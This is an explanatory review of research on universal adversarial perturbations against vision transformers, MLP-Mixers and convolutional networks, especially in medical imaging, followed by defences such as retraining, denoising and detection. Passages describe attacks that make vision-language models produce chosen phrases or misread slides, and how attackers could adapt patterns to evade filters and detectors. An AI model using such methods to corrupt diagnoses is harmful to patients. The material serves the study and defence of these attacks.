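*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested universal perturbations on two vision transformers, four ResNets and two versions of MLP-Mixer. MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 10 grey levels, the limit used in the 2017 paper.

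Benz and his co-authors count every misclassified image as a successful attack, even if the network also misclassifies it without the attack, so the table shows the error rate on clean images first. The last two columns are averages over patterns computed on other networks. "Extra data" marks ResNets pretrained on a very large collection of photographs with hashtags.

| Attacked network | Clean images | Its own pattern | Patterns from other transformers | Patterns from other ResNets |
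|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3% | 93.9% | 42% | 13% |
| ViT-L/16 | 10.7% | 84.8% | 33% | 12% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8% | 98.6% | 96% | 95% |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0% | 98.9% | 96% | 96% |
| ResNet-18 | 16.3% | 93.7% | 44% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 91.9% | 34% | 55% |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 9.6% | 91.2% | 41% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 3.7% | 87.1% | 25% | 51% |

When each model was attacked with a pattern made for it, the transformers failed on 85% to 94% of images and the ResNets on 87% to 94%. The larger transformer had the lowest failure rate, but only by about two percentage points. Benz and colleagues concluded that the two designs showed no obvious gap in robustness when the attacker has access to the model.

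Patterns transferred much better from transformers to ResNets than in the other direction. Those computed on ResNets raised the transformers' error rates by only one to three percentage points above those for clean images, while those computed on transformers caused errors on 25% to 44% of images in the ResNets. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which concerns models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, also notes that recent studies have found that patterns designed for convolutional networks have limited effect on transformers.

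Transformers seem to be harder targets for any pattern made on another model. The pattern from ViT-B/16 caused more errors in the standard ResNet-18 (46.4%) than in ViT-L/16 (32.7%), even though the two ViTs share a design, so similarity between architectures does not fully explain these results. A hospital that used a transformer might be safer from an attacker who had only a public convolutional network, but much less so from one who had the hospital's own model.

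One possible reason is that ResNets depend more on fine detail than transformers do. When Benz and his co-authors removed fine detail from photographs, the ResNets lost accuracy faster. A pattern that exploits this dependence may therefore have little effect on a transformer. Patterns made to fool the transformers showed visible tiles that matched the patches, as expected for models that process images in patches.

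### The MLP-Mixer result

MLP-Mixer failed on more than 95% of images whichever network the pattern came from. It uses patches but not attention, so patches alone evidently don't protect a network. The transformers' resistance to patterns made on other networks may come from attention or from pretraining, since they were pretrained on a larger set of photographs than the Mixers. Benz and colleagues tested versions of the transformers trained on the smaller set, but not with universal perturbations.

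The Mixer figures are also hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper. Image-specific perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, computed on the ResNets, caused the Mixers to make errors on only 24% to 36% of images. The universal patterns came from the same ResNets and were smaller, yet they caused errors on about 95%. MLP-Mixer may be unusually weak against fixed patterns, or the set-up may have been faulty. The paper includes no random control for the universal attack, which would have shown whether any fixed noise of this size has the same effect. Benz and his co-authors say they have no clear explanation.

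### Does the advantage survive matched training?

Many researchers have reported that transformers are more robust, but they mostly tested image-specific attacks on networks that differ in more than architecture. For example, ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights and ResNet-50 about 25 million, and developers usually train them differently. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet alone for the same number of passes, and the networks reached almost the same accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%).

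All of their attacks were image-specific. Against perturbations of about a quarter of a grey level, the transformer classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 17.8%. At 4 grey levels, both scored 0%.

The gap was larger when the attack pasted small textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. The transformer still classified 47.7% of images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. However, the transformer's training had included altered images, such as photographs with a piece of another photograph pasted in. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two of the same kinds of alteration, its accuracy rose to 52.4%, above the transformer's.

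They found a similar explanation for networks trained on adversarial examples. Under a strong attack, the transformer scored 40.3% and ResNet-50 scored 32.3%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds, with the smoother one that transformers use raised its score to 40.3%. The activation function is arguably part of the architecture, but it is unrelated to patches or attention.

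These results make the cause of the gap in transfer less certain, but they do not directly contradict Benz and colleagues, who found no clear gap for universal patterns computed on the attacked network. Bai and colleagues did not test universal perturbations or transfer, so the transformers' resistance to patterns computed on other networks could come from attention, pretraining or the way they were trained. Patterns from other ResNets still fooled the two ResNets with extra pretraining data on more than half of the images, which is some evidence that pretraining is not the whole explanation.

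A transformer can look much more robust than a ResNet if the test uses a very small perturbation or a weak attack. In the image-specific tests of Benz and colleagues, a repeated gradient attack of 0.3 grey levels caused errors on about 60% of images in the two main transformers and 86% to 90% in the standard ResNets. At 3 grey levels, the same attack caused errors on more than 99% of images in all of these models. A weaker one-step attack of that size still caused fewer errors in ViT-L/16 (67.3%) than in ResNet-50 (93.9%).

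### Image-specific attacks on pathology slides

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest medical evidence that transformers are harder to fool. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. Without an attack, the networks performed about equally well, with an AUC of 0.960 for the ResNet and 0.958 for the transformer. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds, which the 2021 comparison of convolutional networks did not do.

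They used six attacks, all image-specific. The table gives the AUC under a repeated gradient attack at three strengths. The conversion to grey levels assumes the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Largest change to a pixel value | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.06 grey levels | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.19 grey levels | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.38 grey levels | 0.429 | 0.827 |

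Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call transformers "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommend them for pathology software, but the attack success rates they report show a smaller difference. At these strengths, five of the six attacks succeeded between about 3.5 and 10 times as often on the ResNet as on the transformer. The difference was much smaller for the sixth attack, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding a pattern.

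To test whether size or pretraining explained the result, they repeated the attacks on BiT, a larger variant of ResNet pretrained on more images. BiT was about as vulnerable as the ordinary ResNet, which is evidence against both explanations. This doesn't rule out the explanation that Bai and colleagues found, because BiT does not reproduce the rest of a transformer's training.

The perturbations were also far smaller than the universal patterns in the 2021 study, which changed pixel values by roughly 10 grey levels under the L-infinity limit. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving a slide would round away a change of 0.38. In an additional test with changes of about 25 grey levels, the gradient attack succeeded on 64.0% of image tiles for the ResNet and 60.9% for the transformer. Most of the transformer's advantage had disappeared at this size, and the researchers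 tested nothing between 0.38 and 25 grey levels.

### Universal attacks on pathology models

The universal pattern that reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h, a transformer, to about 12% changed pixel values by up to 20 grey levels, about 50 times the largest of the three strengths above. The transformers tested in 2022 resisted tiny image-specific perturbations, but that does not show that transformers resist larger universal ones. The two results are compatible because the perturbation size, the attack and the models all differed.

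The same pattern also fooled transformers it was not computed for, reducing Virchow2's accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.42% to 48.69%. This is more transfer than Benz and colleagues saw between two transformers, but the pattern was twice as large, and the pathology models were all trained on the same kind of image.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the transfer. The pattern contains dark spots resembling cell nuclei, which every pathology model has to recognise, and a grid that matches the transformer's patches. The spots fit the earlier finding that universal perturbations contain features of their own. After the attack, maps of how similar each patch was to the model's summary of the image no longer highlighted the relevant tissue.

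Wang and colleagues randomly disabled parts of the attention calculation while computing the pattern. Without this step, the pattern transferred less well to other models. They explain that it had come to depend on how one model distributes attention, which is not exactly the same in other models. Attention may make it somewhat harder to transfer a pattern from one transformer to another, but an attacker can work around this by randomly disabling parts of the calculation.

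The researchers also added the pattern computed from UNI2-h to images given to two convolutional pathology models, KimiaNet and CSCO. The table shows accuracy on two image collections not used to compute the pattern, before and after the attack.

| Image collection | KimiaNet | CSCO |
|---|---|---|
| LC25000 (lung and bowel tissue) | 92.75% → 46.89% | 83.14% → 20.01% |
| Six tumour types | 87.21% → 57.51% | 51.03% → 11.59% |

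LC25000 has five classes of equal size, so a model that gave every image the same label would score 20%. CSCO's accuracy had fallen to that level. The article describes a random control for the foundation models but not for these two networks, so noise alone may account for part of their drop in accuracy.

This is the best evidence that a universal perturbation can transfer between different architectures on medical images. It shows that the poor transfer found on OCT scans and X-rays in 2021 is not a general property of medical images. Wang and colleagues used a larger pattern, a different algorithm and another kind of image, so it is unclear which of these changes improved the transfer.

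The direction of transfer also matters. Both studies found that patterns computed on transformers also fool convolutional networks, but only Benz and colleagues tested the reverse, and they found almost no effect. If the same holds for medical images, an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would do better to compute the pattern on a transformer.

### When the output is text

A vision-language model combines an image encoder, often a vision transformer, with a part that handles text. CLIP and similar models only match images with text, while others pass the image features to a language model, which answers questions or writes a report. An attacker can still add one fixed pattern to every image, but success is harder to define because the output is not one of a few labels.

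A model's answer can change in wording without changing in meaning. A simple text comparison would count "no sign of pneumonia" and "the lungs are clear" as different, though a doctor would act on them in the same way. An attacker may instead want the model to state a particular false diagnosis. The gap between changing the wording and forcing a chosen diagnosis resembles the gap between non-targeted and targeted attacks, but it is much larger, because few of the countless ways to change a paragraph make it contain a chosen phrase.

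In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured both kinds of success on four openly available general models. They first optimised an artificial image to make a model produce a chosen phrase in response to any of 60 questions. A second network then converted this image into faint noise of at most 16 grey levels, which they added to ordinary photographs. The noise is a universal perturbation because it was computed from the artificial image and not from the photographs.

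The researchers used seven target phrases, seven test images and three combinations of source models, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers to clean and perturbed images.

| Measure of success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer changed | 66.4% |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, according to a language model acting as judge | 46.6% |
| Some trace of the attacker's content appeared | 0.756% |
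| Target phrase appeared almost word for word | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers. An attack that disrupts most answers can thus be almost useless for inserting a chosen message. Liu and Lao argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% often mix up disruption and insertion. The few successful insertions were mostly on screenshots and documents, where the model would be expected to copy text anyway.

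The 66.4% average obscures a large difference between models. None of BLIP-2's answers changed across its 2,205 pairs, while more than 99% of the other models' answers did. The 99% figure should be compared with a random control, because the text comparison counts even small changes in wording.

BLIP-2's resistance may not come from its architecture. Liu and Lao list three possible causes: the program that adds the noise may have removed the relevant signal, the optimisation may have given BLIP-2 too little influence, or BLIP-2 may lose the signal when it shrinks the image and compresses its features. They propose an experiment to distinguish between these explanations but have not run it. If shrinking the image is the cause, a different resolution could remove the protection without changing the network.

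*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents universal perturbations for models that receive several images at once. An attacker may control only some of these images, such as an advertisement on a web page. The method computes a small, fixed number of patterns on an openly available model, using a loss that rewards patterns for drawing attention away from the clean images and towards the perturbed ones. Another term in the loss makes the effect less dependent on image order.

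Ishmam and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more often than earlier methods on several models and tasks, including models they did not use to compute the patterns. A medical model that compares a new scan with earlier ones might be vulnerable in the same way, so altering one old image could affect how it reads a new one. This remains a conjecture, because their experiments used general images and questions.

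### Vision-language models in medicine

Wang and colleagues directly tested universal perturbations on medical vision-language models. They took a perturbation computed on another model and added it to the images given to CONCH, a model that matches pathology images with text. The accuracy of a classifier using CONCH's image features fell from 95.6% to 78.9%. When CONCH classified each image by finding the best-matching description, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

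They then computed a pattern on CONCH to attack SlideChat, an assistant that uses CONCH as its image encoder and answers questions about whole slides. A slide is far larger than the encoder's input, so SlideChat processes it in pieces, and they added the same pattern to each piece. Accuracy on questions about oestrogen receptor status, which guides hormone treatment for breast cancer, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. For progesterone receptor status it fell from 70.4% to 61.2%, and across all tasks from 54.2% to 49.1%.

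Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions accumulate as the model combines the pieces of a slide. Some of the damage does survive this step, but SlideChat's overall accuracy fell by only 5.1 points, while UNI2-h's accuracy on individual images fell by 85 points. That hardly suggests accumulation, although the comparison is imperfect because SlideChat was already wrong on nearly half of the questions before the attack.

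Other attacks on medical vision-language models are image-specific. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed a separate perturbation for each of 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and skin photographs. Their program finds the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it unchanged. It changes up to ten background areas by at most 16 grey levels, so that their features resemble those of a picture containing a plausible false diagnosis. The changes are also meant to shift the model's attention from the diseased area to the background.

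Ghosh and colleagues computed the perturbations on four versions of CLIP and tested them on six other models without access to their weights. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to subtle but clinically important errors. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL, both general models, and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. In further experiments, it scored between 0.46 and 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025, and 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, another medical model.

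Medical training did not consistently protect a model, since the two medical models had very different scores. Shifting the model's attention seems to help the attack, because removing that part of the loss lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini. A larger perturbation also raised the score on Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.43 at 4 grey levels to 0.57 at 8.

These scores are not fooling rates, because medical vision-language models also misread clean scans and the results table has no score for unaltered images, only for different attacks. The scores also don't predict how well a universal pattern would work. The program chooses the background areas and the false diagnosis for each image, whereas someone using a fixed pattern would not know where the next patient's disease will appear.

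Budathoki and Dhakal (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, attacked a version of CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever part of an image a text prompt names. Image-specific perturbations of about 2.5 grey levels lowered its Dice score from 0.90 to 0.47 on heart ultrasound, but only from 0.92 to 0.89 on skin photographs. They report in the abstract that they also looked for a universal perturbation and could not find one, but in the conclusion they leave universal perturbations to future work.

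This is weak evidence of robustness. The paper describes no method or results for the universal search, and the image-specific results suggest the attacks were not at full strength. On skin photographs, the repeated gradient attack did less damage than the one-step attack at every size tested, although it should normally do more. On images of bowel polyps, it did less damage at about 8 grey levels than at 2.5. An attack this uneven on single images could easily miss a universal pattern.

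### Which combinations remain untested?

The table shows which questions about universal perturbations these studies tested. "None" means that none of them did so.

| Question | Everyday images | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Does a transformer fail on a pattern computed for it? | Benz and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, pathology only |
| Is it more robust than a convolutional network with the same training? | None | None |
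| Does a transformer's pattern fool convolutional networks? | Benz and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, pathology only |
| Does a convolutional network's pattern fool transformers? | Benz and colleagues | None |
| Is MLP-Mixer vulnerable? | Benz and colleagues | None |
| Does a pattern disrupt a vision-language model's answers? | Liu and Lao, Ishmam and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, pathology only |
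| Can it make such a model give a chosen answer? | Liu and Lao, rarely | None |

None of these studies tested universal perturbations on transformers for the three tasks of 2021 (skin lesions, OCT scans and chest X-rays), or tried to use one fixed pattern to make a medical vision-language model report a chosen diagnosis. The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size on the same medical images, after the same pretraining. Testing each network's pattern on both networks, at several perturbation sizes, would separate the effect of architecture from that of training. It would also show whether medical transformers, too, resist patterns from convolutional networks.

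## Can a medical image model be defended?

A defender can train a model to resist universal perturbations, clean each image before the model processes it, or detect and reject perturbed images. Each approach has worked well in some tests, but often against an attacker who did not account for the defence. When researchers let the attacker adapt, the protection weakened, and in one case it largely disappeared.

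### Retraining on perturbed images

In adversarial retraining, the defender adds perturbations to some of the training images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model further. Hirano and colleagues tested this on Inception V3 in their 2021 study. For each task, they computed ten universal perturbations against the trained network. They left a random half of the training images clean and added a randomly chosen perturbation from the ten to each of the others. After fine-tuning the network on this mixture for five passes, they computed a new perturbation against the retrained network and measured its success on the test images. They ran this cycle five times, with ten new perturbations each time.

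Retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The table gives the fooling rates of non-targeted attacks under the L2 limit, using patterns the same size as those in the main experiment.

| Task | Before retraining | After five rounds | Most common label under the final attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% | 13.1% | None (most scans labelled correctly) |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% | 46.7% | Normal |
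| Skin lesions | 92.2% | 82.1% | Melanoma |

Retraining clearly worked on OCT scans, though not equally well for every class. The final attack changed about 440 of the 3,360 labels. Most of these changes were probably false alarms, because the model still labelled about 40% of the 840 healthy retinas as diabetic swelling.

Retraining the X-ray model mainly stopped false alarms in healthy people and did little to restore its detection of pneumonia. The X-ray figure is close to the 50% ceiling for a model that gives every image the same label, and the retrained network labelled most images normal. If all 252 changed labels went from pneumonia to normal, the model missed about 93% of the patients who had the disease. It had also missed most pneumonia before retraining, when the attack swapped the two labels.

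The smaller drop on skin lesions may not be an improvement either. The attack came almost as close to its one-class ceiling as before, but that ceiling is about 89% for melanoma, compared with 97% to 99% for the labels that dominated before retraining. The dominant class also kept changing, from actinic keratosis in the third round to benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth. Each round of retraining seems to have made one label harder to reach, and the next attack then pushed images toward a different one.

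Retraining worked better against targeted attacks. Hirano and colleagues retrained the networks on patterns aimed at CNV, pneumonia and melanoma, then attacked them again with patterns aimed at the same diagnoses. Before retraining, the targeted success rate was about 95% for all three. After five rounds, it had fallen to the baseline for CNV (25%) and pneumonia (50%), so these attacks no longer had any measurable effect. For melanoma, it fell to 30%, still well above the baseline of 10%.

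These results are better than the paper's abstract suggests, since it reports more robustness "in only very few cases". Retraining may have worked better against targeted patterns than non-targeted ones partly because the targeted patterns were half as large on skin lesions and X-rays. On OCT scans, where both kinds had a relative size of 6%, retraining worked well against both. However, all three target labels were diseases, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would stop a pattern that hides disease.

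In the 2020 study, Hirano and colleagues applied the same retraining procedure to the smaller COVID-Net model, under the L-infinity limit. The fooling rate of non-targeted 2% patterns fell from 87.4% to 22.1%, not far above the 13.4% that random noise had reached before retraining. The retrained model classified almost all normal and COVID-19 images correctly but still misclassified 45 of the 100 pneumonia images. The success rate of 1% patterns aimed at COVID-19 fell from 84.0% to 16.5%, compared with 12.6% for the random control. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%.

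It is unclear why retraining helped COVID-Net so much more than the 2021 X-ray classifier. The non-targeted patterns were about equally strong, at roughly 5 grey levels per pixel if the L2 pattern was evenly spread. Training set size may have mattered, since COVID-Net had 13,569 training images and the other classifier had 1,800, but the networks and labels also differed.

According to both papers, retraining takes a lot of computing. Five rounds require 50 perturbations, not counting those used for testing. At the earlier upper limit of 105,000 gradients per skin-lesion perturbation, generating all 50 would take 5.25 million gradients. That is 15 times the minimum of 350,000 for the original fine-tuning.

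### Why the test needs a fresh attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors made only marginal gains by fine-tuning on precomputed patterns. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a network can learn to ignore ten stored patterns and remain just as vulnerable to a new one. An attacker who can read the defended model's weights only has to run the algorithm again to get a new pattern, so testing with old patterns is a poor measure of protection against that attacker.

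Sun and colleagues measured the difference for their own defence, which retrains a network on images altered to lower the entropy in its deep layers. They attacked the defended networks first with targeted patterns computed before the defence, then with new ones. They used no medical images. The last three rows give the targeted success rates for hand signs, everyday objects and satellite images.

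| Network and data | No defence | Defence, old patterns | Defence, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, hand signs | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, objects | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

The average success rate against the six defended networks is under 3% with old patterns and 23.6% with new ones. The defence still helps considerably, but testing it only with old patterns overstates its protection, because an attacker who adapts succeeds about nine times as often as one who doesn't.

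Some adaptive attacks test a defense harder than others. Sun and his co-authors also tried patterns that avoid the drop in entropy, and these succeeded against the defended ResNet50 on at most 0.1% of images. But they appear to have computed these patterns on the undefended network, and the simpler method of attacking the defended network directly reached a success rate of 11.5%.

The strength of the pattern matters too. ResNet50 was prepared for changes of up to 10 grey levels, and raising the limit to 15 increased the success rate of even old patterns from 0.2% to 11.5%.

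Hirano's group attacked their retrained networks with the same algorithm they had used before, so the fooling rates after retraining are minimums too.

### Stronger adversarial training

Instead of storing patterns in advance, a defender can keep updating the pattern while the network trains. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, training then becomes a contest over the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v\|_p \le \xi}\;\sum_{x} L_\theta(x+v,\,y)$$

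The inner step looks for the pattern that does the most damage to the current network, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The patterns change as the weights change, so the network never has a fixed set to memorise.

Adversarial training is slow. If finding a strong pattern takes $N$ steps, training can take $N+1$ times as long. According to Zhang and colleagues, one method of this kind needs 20 times the computing of normal training. Universal adversarial training is faster because it updates the pattern and the weights together, without a separate search for each update. A later version uses a separate pattern for each class, which greatly improved robustness and spread it more evenly across the classes. That could help a model like the retrained OCT classifier, whose remaining errors were mostly on healthy retinas. The 2021 survey describes adversarial training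 as the only defence that strong white-box attacks had not yet broken.

Making a model more robust may also lower its accuracy on clean images. The next table gives the averages that Sun and colleagues report for several defences on their non-medical networks, with the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten stored universal patterns | 22.3% | 0.0 |
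| Adversarial training, image-specific and targeted | 16.7% | −10.4 |
| Adversarial training, image-specific and non-targeted | 45.5% | −16.8 |
| TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training | 2.2% | −11.0 |
| Extra layers that repair vulnerable features | 1.1% | −2.2 |
| DensePure, repeated denoising and a majority vote | 1.0% | −12.1 |
| Training on low-entropy images | 2.8% | −2 |

The method in the first row is close to the one Hirano's group used, which didn't lower clean accuracy in their study either. TRADES protects much better, but losing 11 points of accuracy would mean about 110 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, even if nobody attacked the model. The comparison may also overstate how well the competing defences work, because Sun and colleagues describe fresh attacks only against their own.

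The evidence described here on adversarial training for medical images still comes from 2020 and 2021. Wang and colleagues suggest using their patterns in adversarial training to "vaccinate" pathology models, but they did not test whether this works. They can compute a pattern from 900 images in about 13 minutes, so producing enough patterns would not be a problem.

### Cleaning the image

If the perturbation consists of fine detail, blurring the image should remove it. Wang and colleagues tested this with a low-pass filter, which keeps the coarse patterns in an image and discards the fine detail. The filter largely restored the pathology models' accuracy under the original attack, without retraining.

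The filtering also removed detail that a pathologist needs. Wang and colleagues express the loss as a reduction in the microscope's numerical aperture, which determines how fine a structure it can resolve. Their mildest filter lowered the effective aperture to about 0.123, which corresponds to a resolution of about 2 micrometres in green light. Their strongest lowered it to 0.0246, or about 11 micrometres. Many cell nuclei are smaller than that, so the strongest filter would blur them away. Wang and colleagues call the loss of image quality clinically unacceptable.

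They then adapted the attack by including the filter in the calculation of the pattern, so that it favoured changes that survive filtering. The new pattern severely reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h despite the filter, and substantially reduced the accuracy of the six models it was not computed for. Koga and Takemoto had already built effective universal perturbations from coarse waves alone, so it is not surprising that removing fine detail did not stop the attack.

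A more selective approach is to train a second network to remove only the perturbation. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, trained such a denoiser for chest X-rays. It estimates the noise in an image and subtracts it. At first they trained it to make the cleaned image $D(x')$ match the original image $x$ pixel by pixel, but this had no effect on accuracy, probably because the perturbation was too small to matter in the comparison. They then compared the scores $f$ that a classifier gives to the two images:

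$$\big\|f(x) - f\big(D(x')\big)\big\|$$

The denoiser worked well for the classifier used in training, a VGG-19 pretrained on ImageNet. Image-specific attacks had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 8%, and the denoiser raised it to 82%.

On COVID-Net, the same denoiser did more harm than the attack. Perturbations computed on VGG-19 lowered COVID-Net's accuracy from 87% to 64%, and denoising the images lowered it further to 33%. Kansal and colleagues report that after denoising, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.50 for normal images and zero for both COVID-19 and pneumonia. A model that labels every image normal would get exactly these scores if the three classes were equally common, so the defence apparently caused the one-class failure that universal perturbations often produce.

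The attacker in this experiment did not adapt to the denoiser, and Kansal and his co-authors do not report accuracy on clean images after denoising. A hospital would need that figure because the denoiser would process every X-ray, and almost none would contain a perturbation.

Simpler processing has had mixed results on ultrasound. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested black-box attacks on a network that outlines nodules. When the attack changed pixels directly, processing the images first recovered up to 36% of the lost Dice score and barely reduced performance on clean images. It produced no statistically significant recovery against an attack that altered the image's frequencies or against SimBA, the image-specific search that Koga and Takemoto adapted.

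### Detecting the pattern

A universal perturbation gives the defender an advantage, since every altered image contains the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish perturbed tissue images from clean ones. The smaller one, with 0.69 million weights, caught 99.66% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of the clean ones. The larger one, with 17.42 million weights, caught 99.78% and wrongly flagged 0.48%.

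A detector leaves the diagnostic model's weights and input images unchanged, so its drawback is false alarms. If one image in 10,000 were perturbed, the larger detector would flag about 48 clean images for every perturbed one. Detection is easier on whole slides, because an attacker who perturbs every piece of a slide creates thousands of perturbed images that could each trigger an alarm, and the software could require many alarms before rejecting the slide.

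These detection rates apply to an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector. Wang and colleagues attacked their low-pass filter with an adapted pattern but report no such attack on the detector. An attacker who had a copy of the detector could add its score to the loss and search for a pattern that misleads both networks, or switch between several patterns.

Other evidence on detection is mixed. According to *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks that concentrate on lesions, earlier research found that adversarial medical images are easy to detect because the perturbations extend far outside the lesion. Concentrating the changes on the lesion may make an attack harder to detect, but a universal pattern can't be concentrated this way. Hirano and colleagues (2020) cite work showing that several general methods, such as reducing an image to its main components, do not easily detect adversarial examples.

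Averaging many images is another way to look for a fixed pattern. Averaging $N$ images shrinks the random differences between them in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, but leaves a pattern shared by all of them at full strength. If pixel values vary between images with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the random variation in an average of 1,000 images is only about 1.6 grey levels, well below a pattern of 5 to 10. A hospital could compare this average with one from images it knows to be clean. None of the studies described here tested this method, and it would not work if an attacker altered only a few scans.

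When the detector reports a pattern, staff still need to find its source. Wang and colleagues propose that they first scan the original glass slide again. If the new image is clean, someone probably altered the old one in storage or during transmission. If the detector still reports a pattern, staff can scan a reference slide known to be clean. A pattern in that image too would suggest that the scanner is the source. Otherwise, the source may be the patient's slide, since an attacker could in principle engrave a pattern on the glass or its cover. Meanwhile, a pathologist can still diagnose the tissue by eye, because the pattern is barely visible.

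### Defences on different architectures

The 2021 retraining experiment used only Inception V3, and the 2020 experiment used only the smaller COVID-Net, so they do not show whether retraining would protect a VGG16 or a DenseNet to the same degree.

Sun and colleagues' results on three ImageNet networks allow a limited comparison of architectures. Without a defence, the success rates of targeted attacks on these networks differed by a factor of 1.2. After the defence, new targeted patterns succeeded five times as often on VGG19 as on GoogLeNet. VGG19 also remained the most vulnerable to non-targeted patterns, with a fooling rate of 55.9%, against 40.8% for GoogLeNet and 26.7% for ResNet50. So the VGG family, which Hirano's group had called relatively robust, gained the least from this defence.

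Training data can evidently affect an attack's success as much as architecture does. The comparison includes two versions of ResNet50, and new patterns succeeded on 11.5% of images for the version trained on ImageNet but on 36.9% for the version trained on satellite images. All the networks were convolutional, and Sun and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

Wang and colleagues tested a defence designed for transformers on their pathology models. It gives the model extra inputs, called robustness tokens, which the defender trains separately for each model. The tokens hardly changed accuracy on clean images, but their effect under attack varied widely. The attacker did not adapt to the tokens and used the pattern computed on the undefended UNI2-h.

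| Model | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 48.7% | 9.96% |

Prov-GigaPath had resisted the pattern best of the three models, but it became the most vulnerable after the tokens were added. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added parameters may create new weaknesses. All three models are vision transformers, so a defence can have opposite effects even on networks of the same broad design.
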